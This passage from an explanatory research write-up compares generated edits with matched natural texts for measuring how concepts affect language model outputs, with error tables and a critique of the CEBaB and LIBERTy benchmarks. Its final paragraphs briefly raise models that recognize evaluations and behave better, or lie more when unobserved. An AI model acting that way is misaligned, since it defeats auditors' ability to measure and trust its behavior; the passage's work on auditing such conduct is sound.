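with the result rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Take a Black woman aged 40, whose codes are 0 for race, 1 for age and 0 for gender, and suppose her noise term is 0.05. The equation gives 0.45, which rounds to 0, so she has a high school education. To produce the counterfactual in which she is a man, the program changes the gender code to 1 and keeps the noise. The result is now 0.85, which rounds to 1, so the man has a bachelor's degree. The program updates everything that depends on education in the same way, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same persona and template. The equations are loosely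 based on labor statistics, and their only purpose is to define a right answer.

The researchers tested three small models trained on these texts, as well as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. The average errors were:

| Method | Interviews | Symptoms | Job applications | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| General-purpose sentence embeddings | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
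| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Matching on the label probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Encoder trained on the task label | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The experiments also measured how often each method put two changes to the same text in the same order as the reference. The edits did so 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Matching on labels did so 69% of the time, and the trained encoder 74%.

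A separate score measures how well each method ranks concepts by their average effect, which is closer to what an auditor needs. The trained encoder ordered 85% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 82% for matching on label probabilities, 77% for matching on labels and 61% for edits.

The best method here is an encoder trained to predict the task label, the same type that failed on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that it learned which differences matter for the task. It worked best when the model under test was DeBERTa, which is the same kind of network as the encoder and was trained on the same label. Its error was then 0.16, compared with 0.38 for matching on labels. For GPT-4o the two errors were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.53. An auditor of a commercial chatbot, who can't train a near-copy of the model, should expect the smaller benefit.

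### Possible reasons for the reversal

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference counterfactuals each benchmark uses. They argue that because people and language models edit texts in similar ways, a benchmark built from human edits measures how well a model imitates human editing. LIBERTy's counterfactuals and the matches both come from the process that produced the data. The best editor in the 2023 results was a small model trained on human edits, which fits this account. Several other differences between the benchmarks could also have contributed.

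Mediators probably don't fully explain the edits' poor results. They could contribute, since the edit of the job application may change only the applicant's gender, while the reference also gives him a degree. CEBaB has no such chains, because none of its four aspects affects another. But matching on labels also holds education fixed, so it should miss the same part of the effect, and it had a lower error than the edits in all three sets of texts. The edits also did worst on the symptom posts, where mediators matter least because five of the seven symptoms don't affect any other concept.

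Toker and colleagues also compared four instructions for the editor, using the job applications and the three small models. Asking only for the concept to be changed gave an error of 0.59. Listing the concepts to keep fixed and the ones that might change gave 0.57, and listing only those to keep fixed gave 0.55. Listing all the concepts and saying some might need adjusting gave the lowest error, 0.54. The researchers describe the 0.57 version as the best and used it in the main experiment. The choice of instruction made little difference, so telling the editor about mediators did not solve its problem. Gemini may still have adjusted them by the wrong amount.

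The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because Toker and colleagues averaged over three matches for each text but describe no such averaging for the edits. In the 2023 study, using ten matches instead of one lowered the error of label matching by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between label matching and edits in LIBERTy. Three matches would give only part of that reduction, and averaging over several edits would have lowered their error a little too.

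GPT-4o wrote the originals, the candidate matches and the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the edits. Any habit in GPT-4o's writing therefore appears in both the matches and the reference. In one published example, the researchers change an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium, which in their causal model can affect only volunteering, but the new statement also adds a mention of leading teams.

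One example can't show that GPT-4o usually writes more impressive statements for better-off applicants. If it does, matched statements from other better-off applicants will also be more impressive, but an edit that changes only the status won't add that difference. LIBERTy counts the difference as part of the concept's effect because only the status changed in GPT-4o's instructions. In a real log, something else could have caused it, making it a confounder. The benchmark may therefore score matching higher for reproducing the kind of unrecorded difference that would bias an audit.

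On the symptom posts, the edits put changes for Llama in the right order only 10% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so something systematic must have gone wrong. The edits may have left Llama's output unchanged, which would count as a disagreement, or moved it in the wrong direction. Wording could also be a factor. When a symptom is absent, GPT-4o's text doesn't mention it, but an editor told to remove dizziness might write "I haven't felt dizzy", which still mentions dizziness. Checking the edited posts would show which of these happened.

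Each benchmark's reference resembles one of the methods it scores. CEBaB compares edits with other edits, and LIBERTy compares matches with texts from the same source as the matches. Toker and colleagues are right that a small edit can't represent everything a concept changes. LIBERTy's reference suits an auditor who wants the total effect, provided that the causal model resembles reality. A human edit is the better standard for measuring the effect of adding the words "I'm a nurse".

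A fairer test for the nurse audit would use questions written by nurses as the reference, instead of edits or a model's rewrites. An auditor could ask several hundred nurses to write a medication question they recently had, and tell a random half of them to mention their job. The difference in refusal rates between the halves would estimate the average effect of mentioning the job, including any change in how the nurses phrase the rest of the question. The auditor could then see whether matched pairs or edits came closer to that estimate. The nurses would be writing for a study, so their messages might still differ from those in a log.

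### Results for the two general-purpose models

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are the closest to the models that auditors test, because the researchers did not train them on the benchmark's texts. Their errors look less favorable to matching than the overall averages do:

| Texts | Model | Edits | Matching on labels | Encoder trained on the task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
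| Interviews | Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Symptoms | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Symptoms | Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Job applications | GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Job applications | Llama 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The symptom posts account for most of the edits' disadvantage. Without them, the average error for these two models is 0.48 with edits and 0.50 with matching on labels. For GPT-4o on the job applications, edits have the lowest error of any method.

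The rankings of average effects show the same pattern. The interviews have seven concepts, which gives 21 pairs of concepts to rank. For GPT-4o, edits ranked 20 of them correctly and matching on labels ranked 17. On the job applications, each method got 21 of 28 right, but on the symptom posts, edits got 12 of 21 and matching got 18. These counts are too small to show which method is better, but they don't support a general rule that matches beat edits.

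Both approaches could also miss a result that an auditor would care about. According to the reference, work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants. The trained encoder and the edits both identified experience and education, but the encoder ranked age third and the edits ranked socioeconomic status third. An auditor who investigated only the top three concepts from either method would have overlooked race.

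Small effects are hard to rank with any method, and they can produce low errors simply because there is little to estimate. In the interviews, all seven concepts had similarly weak effects on Llama. The matching methods had fairly low errors there, between 0.37 and 0.42, but ordered pairs of changes correctly only 50% to 56% of the time.

### From star ratings to refusals and deception

None of these benchmarks measures refusals. A restaurant's rating depends largely on the food, service, ambiance and noise, and CEBaB labels all four, so two reviews with the same labels will usually get similar ratings. Whether a model answers a question about morphine may depend on a single worrying phrase that no label records, so matching on labels could work much less well for refusals.

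LIBERTy makes matching even easier because the program chooses the persona and template independently of the concepts, so nothing outside the list of labeled concepts can influence both a concept and the text. This rules out the kind of confounding that produced the false 8-point gap in the nurse audit. A good score on LIBERTy is therefore not evidence that matching can handle that kind of confounding.

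The benchmarks may also understate how well edits would work in the nurse audit. That audit only requires adding the three words "I'm a nurse", while Gemini had to find and change every trace of a concept in a text of 300 words or more. An audit of tone or dialect is closer to that harder task. The benchmarks also used the 2023 version of ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 Pro as editors. Both are far behind current models, which can probably follow more precise instructions about what to change.

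On the other hand, the scores don't measure any advantage natural texts may have from looking real. The models under test chose from a short list of ratings, diagnoses or risk levels, and nobody checked whether they treated edited texts as tests. An auditor therefore can't use these results to judge whether natural inputs would keep a model from recognizing an evaluation and behaving better because of it.

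The evidence is weaker still for deception. None of the four studies tested matching or editing on a question like whether a model lies more often when nobody appears to be checking its work. Such behavior can develop over many steps, and someone has to judge a long record of actions instead of reading off a probability. Two natural tasks that differ in oversight will often also differ in length, difficulty and available tools, and each of these could affect whether the model has a reason to lie.
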